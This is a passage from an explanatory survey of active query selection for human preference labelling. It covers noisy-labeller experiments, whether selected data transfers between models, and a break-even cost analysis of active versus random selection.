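One study tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each, and measured the true return of the final policy. Both algorithms often did badly when the labeller could give wrong answers, whether at random or on close comparisons. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, labellers who skipped queries or answered "equal" produced better results than a perfect labeller who always chose a side.

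All of these runs selected queries by disagreement, so they do not show whether wrong labels harm active selection more than random selection. In a separate experiment on the four-legged robot, selecting by ensemble disagreement or by a single model's entropy beat random selection, but spreading queries evenly over the candidates did not. The two uncertainty rules received more "equal" answers than the others but still produced better policies. Lee and colleagues suggest that queries chosen for uncertainty are informative even when the human prefers neither clip.

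The result may not apply to other tasks. The researchers also tuned every algorithm separately for each environment, which requires only computation when the labeller is simulated, but a project with human labellers would have to pay for the labels used in tuning.

Later tests with real labels have been less encouraging. BAL-PM needed fewer labels on human comparisons, but Gleave and Irving's ensemble and the five methods that Zhou and Biyik tried showed no clear gain. Nobody has yet repeated the largest language-model experiments with people answering the queries.

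### Training a different model on the same labels

Labels usually remain in use after the model used to select the queries has been replaced. A company may use this year's reward model to select comparisons for labeling, then train next year's model on the same data. Queries selected to correct the first model's weaknesses may be the wrong ones for the next model.

Lowell and colleagues tested whether data selected by one text classifier helps train another, using a support vector machine, a convolutional network and an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order. A model trained on data that another had selected beat a model trained on random data in only 37.5% of cases. In one of the worst cases, a convolutional network trained on product reviews chosen by a committee of LSTMs was 65.2% accurate, compared with 74.1% when trained on the same number of random reviews. Selection worked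 more reliably for finding names in text, where the chosen data helped both kinds of model they tried.

These models predate the pretrained networks engineers now use. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. It used four datasets and three selection rules, with 20 starting sets for each combination. The table counts combinations by whether the selected data did significantly better or worse than random data, averaged over the learning curve up to 1,500 labels.

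| | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model selects and trains | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Different models | 40 | 15 | 17 |
| Different models, ignoring the first 500 labels | 56 | 11 | 5 |

The risk of harm fell as the dataset grew and depended heavily on the selection rule. Choosing the texts with the most uncertain predictions made the second model worse in 11 of 24 cases, while BADGE, a rule that combines uncertainty with variety, did so in only two.

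Jelenić and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have roughly the same decision boundary, the line between one category and another. BADGE picks texts from all along this boundary, so any of the models can use them. Choosing by uncertainty alone tends to pick many similar texts from one part of the boundary at a time, and different models start with different parts. As more labels arrive, each model's texts cover more of the boundary, so the models' datasets become more alike.

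Evidence is mixed on whether preference data that is useful for one language model is also useful for another. Melikidze and colleagues used one ensemble to choose pairs and trained separate models on them, with good results for DPO. But Lin and colleagues found that the best of three datasets for one version of Gemma-2B was the worst for another. Driss and colleagues report that label weights learned with a small reward model also improved larger ones, which suggests that the comparisons useful for different models partly overlap. Their method weights existing labels, so this result is only indirect evidence about choosing new ones.

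Researchers who expect to reuse their labels should favour a rule that selects varied queries, or choose some of the queries at random. The random queries also provide an unbiased sample for testing.

### When selection pays for itself

Suppose random selection needs N labels to reach some level of performance, and active selection reaches it with a fraction ρ of that number. Each label costs p, and choosing a query costs an extra s. Random selection then costs Np in total, while active selection costs ρN(p + s). Active selection is cheaper if

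ρs < (1 − ρ)p

The left side is the cost of selecting queries and the right side is the saving on labels, both per label that random selection would have needed. Dividing both sides by ρ gives the most that selection can cost per query without outweighing the saving.

| Fraction of labels needed (ρ) | Selection must cost less than |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 5 times the label price |
| 1/2 | the label price |
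| 2/3 | half the label price |
| 9/10 | 11% of the label price |
| 1 or more | it never pays |

The overhead of active selection includes generating candidates that nobody will label, scoring them, retraining the reward model more often and keeping labellers waiting. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, generate 30 responses to each prompt and discard 28.

By this rule, the 20-fold slowdown in *Random Is Hard to Beat* could be acceptable for human labels but not for cheap AI labels. Selection added 172 seconds to each cycle, which at $3 per GPU-hour costs at most about 14 cents per label. A comparison that takes a person five minutes at $20 an hour costs $1.67, so if selection had saved a third of the labels, it could have cost up to 83 cents per query and still broken even. If an AI judge supplied labels at one cent each, 14 cents would be far too much. The main problem in that experiment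 was that selection saved no labels, so it would have saved no money even if it had been free.

There are also fixed costs, such as building the system and testing whether it works. If these come to F, selection pays only when

N[(1 − ρ)p − ρs] > F

Suppose random selection needs 10,000 labels at $2 each, and active selection needs two thirds as many but costs an extra 14 cents per query. Active selection then saves about $5,700. Checking the method beforehand with 2,000 extra random labels would cost $4,000, leaving $1,700 for engineering. A project with half as many labels would lose money if it paid for the same check.

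Nobody knows ρ in advance, so the comparison has to include the chance that active selection does worse than random selection. A selection rule might be equally likely to need two thirds as many labels as random selection or 10% more. If selecting each query costs a tenth as much as labeling it, the total bill is 27% lower in the good case and 21% higher in the bad one. The average saving is only 3%, before any fixed costs.

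The fraction of labels needed also depends on what they are used for. In the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, the best selection rules needed about a sixth of the labels for DPO, but about two thirds to match the original dataset when training a reward model. By the break-even rule, a selection method that costs as much per query as the label would save money for DPO but lose money for reward model training.
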